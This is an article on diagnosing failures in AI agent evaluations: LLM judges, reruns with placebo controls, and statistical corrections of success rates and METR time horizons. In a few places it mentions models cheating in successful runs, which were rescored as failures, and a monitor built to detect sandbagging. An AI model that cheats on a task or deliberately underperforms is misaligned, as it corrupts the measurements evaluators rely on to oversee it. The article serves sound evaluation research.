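When a language model mislabels another model's failure, it may be unable to understand the transcript, or its prompt may be at fault. Shi and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.48 for time-outs when given the original short definition, but zero when given elaborate instructions for recognising them. Someone who had tried only the elaborate version might have concluded that the model couldn't recognise time-outs.

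Pilditch and colleagues accept that a judge can make an evaluation harder to understand. It produces more text to interpret, can sound too confident, and may make mistakes that are hard to verify.

Defenders of automated classifiers usually argue that a classifier has a narrower task than the agent had, and that people can check its answers. If each label links to the relevant part of the transcript, a reviewer can check it without reading the whole run. Evaluators can also compare the classifier's labels with a sample of human labels to estimate how often it is wrong, so they don't need a second model to judge the first.

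Agreement between models can't replace those human labels. To select tasks for their benchmark, Shi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check whether each task was fair and difficult for the right reasons. On a subset of 74 tasks, its decisions agreed well with those of Claude Opus 4.7 (kappa 0.75). But human reviewers using the same criteria kept just over 110 of the 307 tasks that Gemini accepted. The rest weren't necessarily broken, because reviewers could also mark a task as unsure, but the agreement between the two models didn't indicate that people would keep so few.

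Measuring a classifier's accuracy depends on having reliable labels from people. People can usually tell from a transcript whether an agent refused or cheated, but they often disagree about why a run failed, so a classifier that matches one group's labels may contradict another's. METR had no confirmed natural examples of sandbagging to test a monitor on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using automated systems to rank likely decisive steps and group similar failures, and recording their suggestions separately from the diagnosis a person signs.

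## Can rerunning a task with the suspected cause removed confirm the diagnosis?

Naming the cause of a failure implies that the run would have gone better without it. Rereading the transcript can't settle this, because it shows only what the agent did. An evaluator can test the claim by restoring the run to just before the suspected step, changing one thing, such as a broken tool, an incorrect message or the agent's action, and letting the agent continue. If the agent succeeds more often than it does from the same point without the change, the suspected cause mattered.

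### How much is one success worth?

The comparison with unchanged reruns is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway. Suppose unchanged reruns succeed 40% of the time and a true fix would raise this to 80%. One success after the fix is twice as likely if the diagnosis is right as it is if the change does nothing, so it favours the diagnosis only 2 to 1. One failure counts against the diagnosis 3 to 1, because the probabilities of failure are 20% and 60%. For s successes in n reruns, the likelihood ratio is

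(0.8 / 0.4)^s × (0.2 / 0.6)^(n − s) = 2^s / 3^(n − s)

If a task succeeds in 40% of unchanged reruns and would succeed in 80% with the true cause of failure removed, five successes in five reruns without the suspected cause favour the diagnosis 32 to 1. Four successes in five favour it only about 5 to 1. Even when the diagnosis is right, all five reruns would succeed only about a third of the time, and an evaluator would typically need about ten reruns to reach 32 to 1. If unchanged reruns succeeded only 4% of the time, a single success would favour the diagnosis 20 to 1.

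The evaluator also has to estimate how often the agent succeeds when nothing is changed, which takes more runs. Two successes in five unchanged reruns are compatible with any true success rate from about 5% to 85%.

Unchanged reruns also give direct evidence of whether the model is capable of the task. If the agent genuinely completes the task in 40% of them, the model can do it, and the diagnosis only helps explain why it isn't reliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies a similar idea to single steps. The software has the same model choose again at one step, without any help, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far, this method has been tested only on synthetic examples.

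### Repair or luck

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much luck affects results. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. They set the model to temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness, but when they reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

They then compared several ways of repairing the failures. For some, they restarted the system, fed it the recorded responses up to a chosen step, and ran everything after that live.

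| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Rerun the whole task unchanged | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice about the symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

The targeted intervention did far better than the random one, so restarting partway through can't explain the improvement. But the random intervention came without advice about a symptom, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much from the advice.

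A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original problem. In one task, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the web pages they retrieved didn't contain the observations. In an unchanged rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general weather patterns.

### Testing hypotheses about failed runs

*DoVer* turns each diagnosis into an edit to the failed run. In its main experiments, GPT-4o split failed Magentic-One runs at each point where the system had made a new plan, and looked for a mistake in each part. It then rewrote the plan or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent, and the system continued from there three times. These reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on tasks from Who&When and 27.5% of the time on easier tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. For a different system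 solving maths problems, 49.0% of reruns succeeded.

The researchers called a hypothesis validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded. If fewer succeeded but at least two carried out the edit, they called the hypothesis partially validated when those reruns got substantially further than the original run, and refuted when they didn't. They called the remaining hypotheses inconclusive.

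| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

More than half of the 234 hypotheses therefore remained undecided. In one inconclusive case, the edit required the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. The researchers added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDFs. With these changes, *DoVer*'s edits could solve three previously undecided cases. Both changes would help on many tasks, so the obstacles they removed look spurious under METR's definition.

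The validated hypotheses also need some caution. With the earlier example's success rates of 40% and 80%, a useless edit would pass the two-out-of-three test 35% of the time. The risk is probably lower on these tasks because the agents found them hard. The researchers also tried two methods in which the model criticises its final answer, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA cases from Who&When. But neither method continued from the edited step with the original message, so the results don't show how many reruns would have succeeded without the edit.

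*AgentDebug* also reruns the agent from the step it identifies as the root cause, with corrective feedback. This raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher repair rate, 555 of 1,299 failures (43%), but its test is more lenient because it counts a step as responsible if any of three replacements leads to success. If continuations succeeded 40% of the time regardless of the replacement, a step that didn't cause the failure would still have a 78% chance of being counted as responsible. On three of the four benchmarks, which supplied 354 of the 555 repairs, a model also predicted the outcome instead of having the agent continue the task.

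### Comparing each fix with a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a stricter control. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. Another model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step and checks that every earlier tool output is identical. The original agent then continues five times after the replacement and, as a placebo, five times after its original action.

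Of the 13 models that proposed replacements, Grok 4.7 had the highest score. The agent succeeded in 55.8% of continuations after Grok's replacements and in 4.5% after the placebo, a difference of 51.3 percentage points. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The placebo has to start from the same step as the fix, because the chance of recovery depends on where the agent restarts. The unchanged agent succeeded 27.7% of the time from randomly chosen steps, far more often than from the steps Grok chose.

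One failed run shows why a successful fix doesn't identify a unique cause. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its confirmation email was missing or incomplete. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once after the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none after the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which led to no successes, compared with three after the placebo. A reviewer who insisted on a single decisive step would have to reject one of the two fixes that worked.

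Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. These aren't necessarily capability failures, since changing a single action may not have been enough to repair them. Canale and Soulis excluded crashes, runs that exhausted their step budget, and failures from which the agent often recovered by itself, so their repair rates don't estimate how many failures in an ordinary evaluation have a simple fix.

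### Installing the missing tools

An evaluator can apply the same fix to a whole benchmark instead of repairing runs one at a time. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Introducing Docent* for InterCode, a set of beginner-level security puzzles. Docent is Transluce's software for searching transcripts and resuming runs from saved points. GPT-4o attempted 79 puzzles five times each, and a search for reasons it got stuck found many missing tools.

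The researchers enabled network access and installed eight command-line programs and six Python packages. The success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%, a gain equal to about 30% of the original failures. The original runs served as the control, and with almost 400 runs in each condition, the gain is unlikely to be luck. This is apparently the experiment that Kirgis and colleagues describe as installing Python packages. In its short summary, Transluce also credits the packages alone, but network access helped too. One puzzle required the agent to download a program, and GPT-4o solved it reliably once it had internet access.

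These failures fit METR's definition of spurious well, because the tools were useful across many puzzles and didn't contain the answers. But 11 puzzles remained unsolved in all five attempts. Four of these were broken. Two needed the agent to view images, which the scaffold didn't support, and two had wrong reference answers. In one of the latter, the agent had to look up the owner of an internet address, and the owner had changed since the puzzle was written.

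### When a hint supplies the missing skill

GPT-4o solved five of the other seven puzzles after hints or edits to its work. Some of these successes could be luck, since an agent that succeeds 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Even where a hint clearly helped, it may have supplied a skill the agent lacked.

One puzzle asked the agent to recover a secret number M from an encrypted number C, where C is the remainder when M^e is divided by a known number N. This means that

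M^e = C + k × N

for some whole number k. The instructions said that M^e wasn't much larger than N, so k must be small, and the agent could try one value after another. GPT-4o didn't think of writing the equation this way until the researchers told it to "rewrite the formula", after which it solved the puzzle. The result shows that GPT-4o could do the algebra, but the prompt had pointed it to the key idea.

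In another puzzle, GPT-4o kept writing code that relied on variables from earlier tool calls, despite a warning in its instructions that the tool didn't save them. The researchers edited its code three times before the agent succeeded. Rerunning the puzzle with a tool that saves variables would better test whether this failure was spurious, since that change would help on other tasks and wouldn't require anyone to correct the agent's code.

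Evaluators can measure how much a hint contributes by giving several levels of help. *LEAF* (2026) restarted robot-controlling agents after failed attempts and told them either only that they had failed, or also the measured error, the hidden cause or the fix. On failures that were hard to see, asking Claude Opus 5.5 to verify every goal raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, while naming the cause raised it to 88%. Naming the cause gives the agent a diagnosis it couldn't make itself, even with a general instruction to verify its work. Most of these failures therefore look like capability failures, at least until someone finds a better general instruction.

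### When the fix doesn't help

A correct diagnosis can fail the test if a second obstacle follows the first. In another InterCode puzzle, GPT-4o couldn't open a disk image containing the hidden flag. Suggesting a suitable tool solved that problem but didn't improve the success rate. The agent now found a suspicious file but ignored it. It succeeded only after a further hint that the flag might be in the unused disk space near that file. An evaluator who stopped after the first hint might have concluded that the trouble with the disk image was irrelevant.

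The electricity meter run also had two obstacles, the grader's rule and the March error. The evaluator can detect such combinations by testing each fix separately and then both together. Testing every combination of fixes requires four conditions for two suspected causes, including the unchanged one, and 32 for five. Measuring partial progress, as *DoVer* does, can show that a fix removed one obstacle even if the agent then ran into another.

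A fix can also harm runs that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a critic that interrupts agents when it expects them to fail. On GAIA tasks, the small model Qwen-3-8B scored 18.9% without interruptions and between 8.9% and 14.5% with them, depending on the method. On a different benchmark, the model first gave the correct Cantonese slang term for Westerners, "gweilo", but after three interruptions it answered in Chinese characters instead of the required English spelling. Evaluators should therefore test a proposed fix on successful runs too. If it makes some failed runs succeed but causes other runs to fail, METR would call the original failure a tradeoff.

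### Restoring the run, and paying for it

The test also assumes that the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked this in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They restored 24 saved states that looked identical to the originals, but the continuation differed from the original run in nine cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched.

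Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, so comparing them wouldn't have exposed the problem. The final grades never differed, and a fixed program replaced the model, so it is unclear how often such mismatches would change a diagnosis. Live websites are harder to restore than a simulation. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia's server rejected a request it had answered in the original run.

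For long tasks, cost may be the biggest obstacle. If a task takes a day, ten reruns with the fix and ten without would take 20 days of agent time. The evaluator can run them in parallel but still has to pay for them all. Restarting from a point near the end of the task is cheaper, but this doesn't help much if the suspected mistake came early.

Evaluators can learn more from the same number of reruns by grouping failures with the same suspected cause. If 20 runs seem to have failed because of a missing package, evaluators can rerun each one once with the package and once without it. This takes 40 reruns, the same number as rerunning a single failure 20 times each way. Evaluators learn less about any one run, but they also test whether the fix works across tasks, which METR's definition of a spurious failure requires.

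## How should the spurious-failure rate change a reported success rate?

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should correct for every spurious failure in the final test. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Capability failures still count as failures. Evaluators can treat tradeoff failures as spurious, or try to fix them on practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain. In practice, many evaluators instead leave runs with spurious failures out of the calculation.

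### Three rates from the same runs

Suppose an agent makes n = 100 runs, of which s = 40 succeed and m = 18 fail spuriously. The success rate could be any of the following.

| What happens to the 18 spurious failures | Formula | Rate | How often they would have succeeded without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| They count as failures | s / n | 40.0% | Never |
| The evaluator excludes them | s / (n − m) | 48.8% | As often as the other 82 runs |
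| They count as successes | (s + m) / n | 58.0% | Always |

All three are versions of the same formula, (s + qm) / n, where q is the share of the m spurious failures that would have succeeded without the fault. Excluding the spurious failures is equivalent to assuming that q is 40/82, the success rate of the remaining runs.

Rerunning the tasks replaces this assumption with data. If the evaluator fixes the fault, repeats the 18 runs and sees four successes, the overall success rate becomes 44%. Eighteen reruns are a small sample, so q could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%, which puts the overall rate between about 42% and 48%, ignoring chance variation in the other 82 runs. This is still much narrower than the range from 40% to 58%.

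But rerunning only the failed runs can inflate the score. Suppose the reviewers were wrong about all 18 runs, and the agent has a 40% chance of success on any attempt. Repeating those runs would add about seven successes and raise the score to 47%, even though there was nothing to fix. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the fix and repeating every run, including the successful ones, but this requires more runs.

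Patching a run instead of repeating it saves more time when the run is long. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested agents on games whose rules they had to work out. Half of the playthroughs took more than 4 hours and 26 minutes, and the longest took 53 hours. If the agent's software crashed or showed no activity for over 30 minutes, a supervisor program restarted it, up to ten times per game. The game and the agent's files survived, but the agent lost its conversation history and had to work out from the files what it had been doing. Restarting an agent this way may leave some of the damage in place. A person who patches a run by hand may instead give the agent more help than a working set-up would have.

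An evaluator who can't rerun or patch anything can report a range of 40% to 58%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends this kind of range as a starting point whenever outcomes are missing. The width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 18 percentage points. Assuming that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones gives a single figure, but that figure may be much less credible than the range.

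The share of runs missing from a success rate can be large. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and excludes infrastructure failures, which made up about 27% of the original runs. If an agent succeeded in half of the remaining runs, its success rate over all the original runs could range from 36.5% to 63.5%, depending on how many of the excluded runs would have succeeded. The analysis includes runs that timed out and grades whatever the agent had produced by then, and 11.8% of those runs passed. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action* (2026), only 11 of 2,073 runs went unscored, so how they are counted could change the overall rate by at most about half a percentage point.

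Evaluators also have to decide which failures belong in m. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran companies in a simulated supply chain, and the software treated any failed request to a model as an order for zero goods. Some requests failed because the researchers had exceeded a limit of 20 per minute, and these failures stopped once the researchers sent requests more slowly. In seven other cases, a DeepSeek model used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. According to the paper, a larger allowance probably wouldn't help, so these may be real failures of the model. *MANGO Arena* recommends separately reporting how often an agent never made a decision, which lets readers choose how to treat those cases.

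Written rules about which runs to rerun or exclude make those choices easier to check. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), researchers reran any run whose outcome the test set-up had decided, and kept a record of the original. They didn't rerun a test when the agent never sent the email that would have triggered the next part, because the agent was responsible for that. They also excluded some runs because of problems with the simulated users, but found that including them all would have changed no agent's rates by more than 0.8 points.

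### Hard tasks may lose more runs

Excluding spurious failures works badly if they are concentrated in the hard tasks. Suppose the 100 runs break down as follows.

| Tasks | Runs | Successes | Spurious failures | Raw rate | Rate after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 35 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 18 | 10% | 15.6% |
| All, pooled | 100 | 40 | 18 | 40% | 48.8% |

The average of 70% and 15.6% is 42.8%, six points below the pooled figure. The pooled figure is too high because excluding 18 hard runs raises the share of easy runs from half to 61%. It implies that about nine of the 18 lost runs would have succeeded. The agent succeeded in only five of the 32 hard runs that worked properly, and at that rate we would expect about three.

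To correct for this, the evaluator calculates the exclusion rate separately for each group of tasks and then averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the planned runs:

rate = w₁ × s₁ / (n₁ − m₁) + w₂ × s₂ / (n₂ − m₂) + …

Statisticians call this stratification. It still assumes that the lost runs resemble the others in their group, so the groups should be as uniform as possible. The best comparison is usually with other runs of the same task. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the agent succeeded in all eight runs on 77 of 150 tasks and failed in all eight on 28. If one run of a task is lost and the other seven succeeded, the lost run would probably have succeeded too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar pattern in METR's data. An agent's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared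 with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

This comparison is impossible when the same fault affects every run of a task. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of dependent steps, 190 of the 409 failures on the longest tasks came from two task families that the researchers had flagged as faulty. Excluding every run of a task removes the task from the test, as happened when METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs. The evaluator then has to repair and rerun the task, or estimate the result from similar tasks.

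One way to do the latter is with a hierarchical model, which groups runs by task and tasks into larger groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The model's estimate of a task's success rate depends mostly on the task's own runs if there are many, and more on similar tasks if there are few. Suppose hard tasks have an average success rate of 15%, and one of them has only two usable runs, one of which succeeded. If the group average counts for as much as ten runs, the estimate for that task is (1.5 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 21%, instead of the 50% its own runs alone would give.

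*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark when the amount of data varied. NIST, the US standards agency, compared a similar type of model with simpler methods and found that a well-specified model gives similar accuracy estimates and measures their uncertainty more efficiently, but needs more assumptions. Neither comparison was about spurious failures. If a fault mainly hits runs that were already going badly, even other runs of the same task give a misleading picture of how the lost runs would have ended.

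### Long runs are more exposed to breakdowns

If breakdowns that end a run, such as a lost connection, occur at a constant rate λ per hour, a run of t hours escapes them with probability e^(−λt). At 0.05 per hour, an eight-hour run escapes with probability e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. If breakdowns are also unrelated to how well the agent is doing, then

observed success rate = success rate without breakdowns × e^(−λt)

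so an observed rate of 40% implies a rate of about 60% without them. This is the same as excluding the 33 runs out of 100 that we would expect to break down.

To estimate λ, the evaluator divides the number of breakdowns in the logs by the total running time. With 30 breakdowns in 600 hours, the estimate is 0.05 per hour, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.034 to 0.071. The corrected success rate of 60% could then be from about 52% to 71%, even if we treat the observed 40% as exact.

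Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a human. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Failure rates add up in this model, so evaluators can't estimate the breakdown rate from a graph of success against task length without also reading logs. If an agent works at human speed and its own mistakes give it a half-life of eight hours, breakdowns at 0.05 per hour would shorten this to about five hours. Agents rarely work at exactly human speed, so evaluators need to convert between human time and running time.

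But the graph can't separate breakdowns from the model's own mistakes, and even the overall pattern of failure is hard to infer from it. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind after an analysis by Gus Hamilton and concluded that the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao then showed that the graph doesn't support this conclusion either. If every task has its own constant failure rate, the average rate will still seem to fall as tasks get longer, because an agent's successes on long tasks come mainly from tasks with low failure rates. The graph could look the same even if the failure rate rose during each task.

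Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they are in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. Counting the breakdowns in the logs does not require this assumption.

The correction for breakdowns also assumes that they occur independently of how well the agent is doing, which is doubtful because struggling agents tend to run longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the failed runs of three coding agents had between 12.6% and 82.5% more steps than their successful ones. A run that would have failed anyway therefore has more time to break down before it finishes.

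Suppose an agent would succeed in 60 of 100 runs if nothing broke down, with successful runs taking six hours and failed ones nine. At 0.05 breakdowns per hour, about 44 of the 60 successes and 26 of the 40 failures would finish. Excluding the broken runs gives a success rate of about 64%, which is too high because the longer, failing runs are more likely to break down and be excluded. The evaluator can correct this by counting each completed success as e^(λt) successes, where λ is the hourly breakdown rate and t is the run's length in hours. Here each success counts as 1.35, which brings the total back to about 60 of the 100 runs. The evaluator has to know how long each successful run took, but not how long the broken runs would have taken.

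Rodionov worried about the same bias, since replacing only the interrupted runs would discard difficult games and keep easy ones. He decided to discard and replay a whole set of 25 games if any of them had an unrecoverable technical failure. He did this once, when a server restarted before most of the games had finished.

The rule works well for an interruption like that one, which would have hit the set however well the agents were playing. It doesn't help if failures strike individual games at random, because waiting for a set with no failures favours short games, just as replaying only the interrupted games would. But the rule still stops researchers from choosing which results to keep.

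Sometimes spurious failures clearly have little to do with performance. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), about 6% of the samples failed. More than 95% of the recorded errors came from external infrastructure, and they were clustered, with every new run failing for a short period and then none. The researchers inferred that most of these runs had failed before the model produced any output. Excluding such runs is unlikely to cause bias, although the formula that assumes a constant hourly rate wouldn't describe them. The researchers would have been more worried if the model's own actions had crashed the environment, or if long outputs had been more likely to fail.

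### Allowing for mistakes by reviewers

So far, the calculations have assumed that reviewers correctly identify the 18 spurious failures. There are 60 failures in total, so the observed spurious share is 30%. How far this is from the true share depends on two properties of the reviewers (or of an automated classifier). One is their recall on spurious failures, which statisticians call sensitivity. The other is specificity, the share of other failures that they correctly label as not spurious. The observed share combines correct labels with false alarms:

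observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. The table applies it to the 60 failures.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated spurious share | Spurious failures | Success rate if they all count as successes |
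|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 18 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 28.6% | about 17 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 9.1% | about 5 | 45% |

With a specificity of 0.9, the false alarms roughly cancel out the spurious failures that the reviewers missed. At 0.75, about 14 of the 18 labels are false alarms. Specificity matters so much here because most of the failures aren't spurious.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who labels failures at random. The formula divides any error in the observed share by J, so the error grows as J shrinks. An error of one percentage point becomes about 1.4 points if J is 0.7 and 10 points if J is 0.1.

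The formula can also give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct a language model's judgements of film recommendations, but estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected figures were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check found no defects in one batch of conversations, although human reviewers had confirmed 23. No formula could have recovered those defects, because the check had flagged nothing.

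### Allowing for small samples

Reviewers often read only some of the failures, which adds sampling error. If they find that 9 out of 30 failures are spurious, the estimate is again 30%. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2k ± z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)

where p is the observed share, k is the number of failures reviewed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 17% to 48%. Suppose these 30 failures are a random sample from 600, in a test of 1,000 runs with 400 successes. There could then be anywhere from about 100 to 287 spurious failures, and counting them all as successes gives a rate between 50% and 69%.

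The interval is too narrow if the 30 failures come from only a few tasks, because failures on the same task often have the same cause. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when it used a classifier to compare reviews of scientific papers. It repeatedly drew random samples of whole papers, rather than individual pairs of comments, and varied the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time to reflect their uncertainty. An evaluator of agents could do the same with whole tasks.

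A classifier can label all 600 failures, which removes most of the sampling error, but people still have to measure its accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the Rogan–Gladen formula with an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. The variance of the corrected share θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/k + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

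where p is now the share that the classifier flags and k is the number of failures it labels. Its specificity is q₀, measured on m₀ failures that people judged not to be spurious, and its sensitivity is q₁, measured on m₁ that they judged spurious.

Suppose the classifier flags 180 of the 600 failures as spurious, and people have labelled 100 spurious and 100 genuine failures to measure its accuracy. If its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.9, correcting for its errors gives an interval of about 19% to 37% for the true spurious-failure rate. If its specificity is 0.75 instead, the interval is 0% to 23%.

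If people instead labelled a random 200 of the 600 failures and found 60 to be spurious, the Wilson interval would be 24% to 37%, which is more precise than the estimate that uses the classifier. Lee and colleagues worked out when a classifier is worth using in this way. By their formula, if 30% of failures are spurious and the classifier is equally accurate on spurious and genuine failures, it must be right about 87% of the time to improve on the human labels alone, even with unlimited transcripts. None of the seven language models they tested as judges of chatbot answers met the corresponding standard, although stronger models came closer.

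Evaluators can also combine the human and classifier labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested PPI++, which starts with the human estimate and adjusts it if the classifier flags the reviewed sample at a different rate from the other failures. Suppose people label 30% of their sample as spurious, while the classifier flags 34% of that sample but only 31% of the other failures. The sample probably contains slightly too many spurious failures. With the better kind of classifier described above, PPI++ would multiply the three-point difference by about 0.7 and lower the estimate to 27.9%. With a poor classifier, the multiplier is close to zero, so the result stays close to the human estimate.

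Both methods depend on how well the labelled examples represent the new failures. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works if spurious failures are more common in the new test than in the examples, as long as the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI++ needs human labels from the new test or another test with a similar share of spurious failures.

A classifier's sensitivity and specificity can differ a lot between the models it judges. Fiedler used one language model to judge two others' answers to biology questions. The judge's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. The second model was 4.8 points more accurate, but correcting both scores with the same error rates made it seem 33 points less accurate. A classifier of agent failures could mislead in the same way if its error rates are measured on a model that refuses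 openly and then applied to one that quietly avoids the task. Evaluators should therefore measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model they compare.

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Nobody seems to have measured how well reviewers agree on which failures are spurious, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals show.

### Which figure should an evaluator use?

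When a test is meant to put an upper limit on risk, the most suitable figure is (s + m) / n. An attacker could remove the spurious obstacles, and the evaluator doesn't know how many of the affected runs would then succeed. METR describes its assessments of AI companies' models as mainly an attempt to set upper limits on risk. In its guidelines, METR also warns evaluators not to lower the score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat, and it treats a significant drop in the score as evidence of gaming.

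The way an evaluator treats spurious failures can determine whether a model counts as dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues use a hypothetical safety threshold of 25% on a benchmark to point out that it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs and fails spuriously in eight. Its success rate is 20% if the spurious failures count as failures, 21.7% if they are excluded, and 28% if they count as successes. An evaluator who reported only one of the first two figures would miss the possibility that the model is over the threshold.

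Even (s + m) / n isn't an upper limit if reviewers miss some spurious failures. In the main example, if reviewers raised no false alarms but found only 80% of the spurious failures, there would be 22 or 23 spurious failures instead of 18, and (s + m) / n would rise from 58% to about 62%. A cautious evaluator would therefore use the top of the interval for m. The result still applies only to these tasks and this level of elicitation, since further work might overcome some capability failures too.

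A developer could reasonably object that counting every spurious failure as a success exaggerates what the model can do. On the hard tasks in the main example, it raises the rate from 10% to 46%, although the agent succeeded in only 15.6% of the hard runs that worked properly. The best response is to fix the faults and rerun the affected tasks. If that isn't possible, the high figure is still safer for deciding on safeguards, because using a lower one means assuming that the model would have failed in at least some of the runs that didn't test it properly.

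The high figure is misleading as a forecast of typical performance. The best choice depends on whether the same faults will occur in real use. A company that will run the agent with the same unreliable tools should expect about the raw rate of 40%. If the failures came from a faulty grader, they won't affect users, so the stratified rate of 42.8% is a better forecast. That rate is also better if the failures were crashes that users will notice and can fix by starting again, though users will have to pay for the extra attempts.

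Evaluators also need to review the successes. METR called looking for faults only in failed runs "a highly biased procedure", since this can only raise the score. If the agent cheated in five of its 40 successful runs, the raw rate falls to 35%. The upper figure may not fall, because the agent might have been able to do those five tasks properly. Unless the evaluator blocks the shortcut and reruns them, the range of possible rates widens from 40–58% to 35–58%.

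## What did adjustment do to published results, and what should a report state?

METR has published several time horizon estimates for the same model, each with a different treatment of faulty tasks and cheating. The highest estimate was almost twice the lowest for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, tested in November 2025, and more than 20 times the lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026.

### Seven tasks and 14 runs

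METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 170 tasks and estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It then read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model to check whether faulty tasks were lowering the score. Some of the failures seemed genuine, but seven tasks were ambiguous or depended on something the agent's set-up didn't allow. Removing these tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

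The original estimate already included a correction in the other direction. Reviewers had confirmed cheating in 14 of the 385 runs METR checked, and METR had rescored those runs as failures. The table shows all four combinations.

| Cheating runs count as | Seven faulty tasks | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Included | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Failures | Removed | 3 h 28 min | Not reported |
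| Successes | Included | About 3 h 48 min | Upper end about 10 h |
| Successes | Removed | About 5 h 15 min | 2 h to about 17 h 20 min |

The seven tasks were only 4% of the suite, and the 14 runs were only 4% of those checked. They had such a large effect because the horizon depends mostly on tasks near the length at which the agent starts to fail, and METR had few of these. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks in the relevant range and notes that one or two more successes there would raise the horizon significantly.

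Horizons at higher reliability levels are even more sensitive to faulty tasks. In a post on the measure's limits, one of its main developers at METR explained that if broken tasks kept every model's score at 98% or below, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

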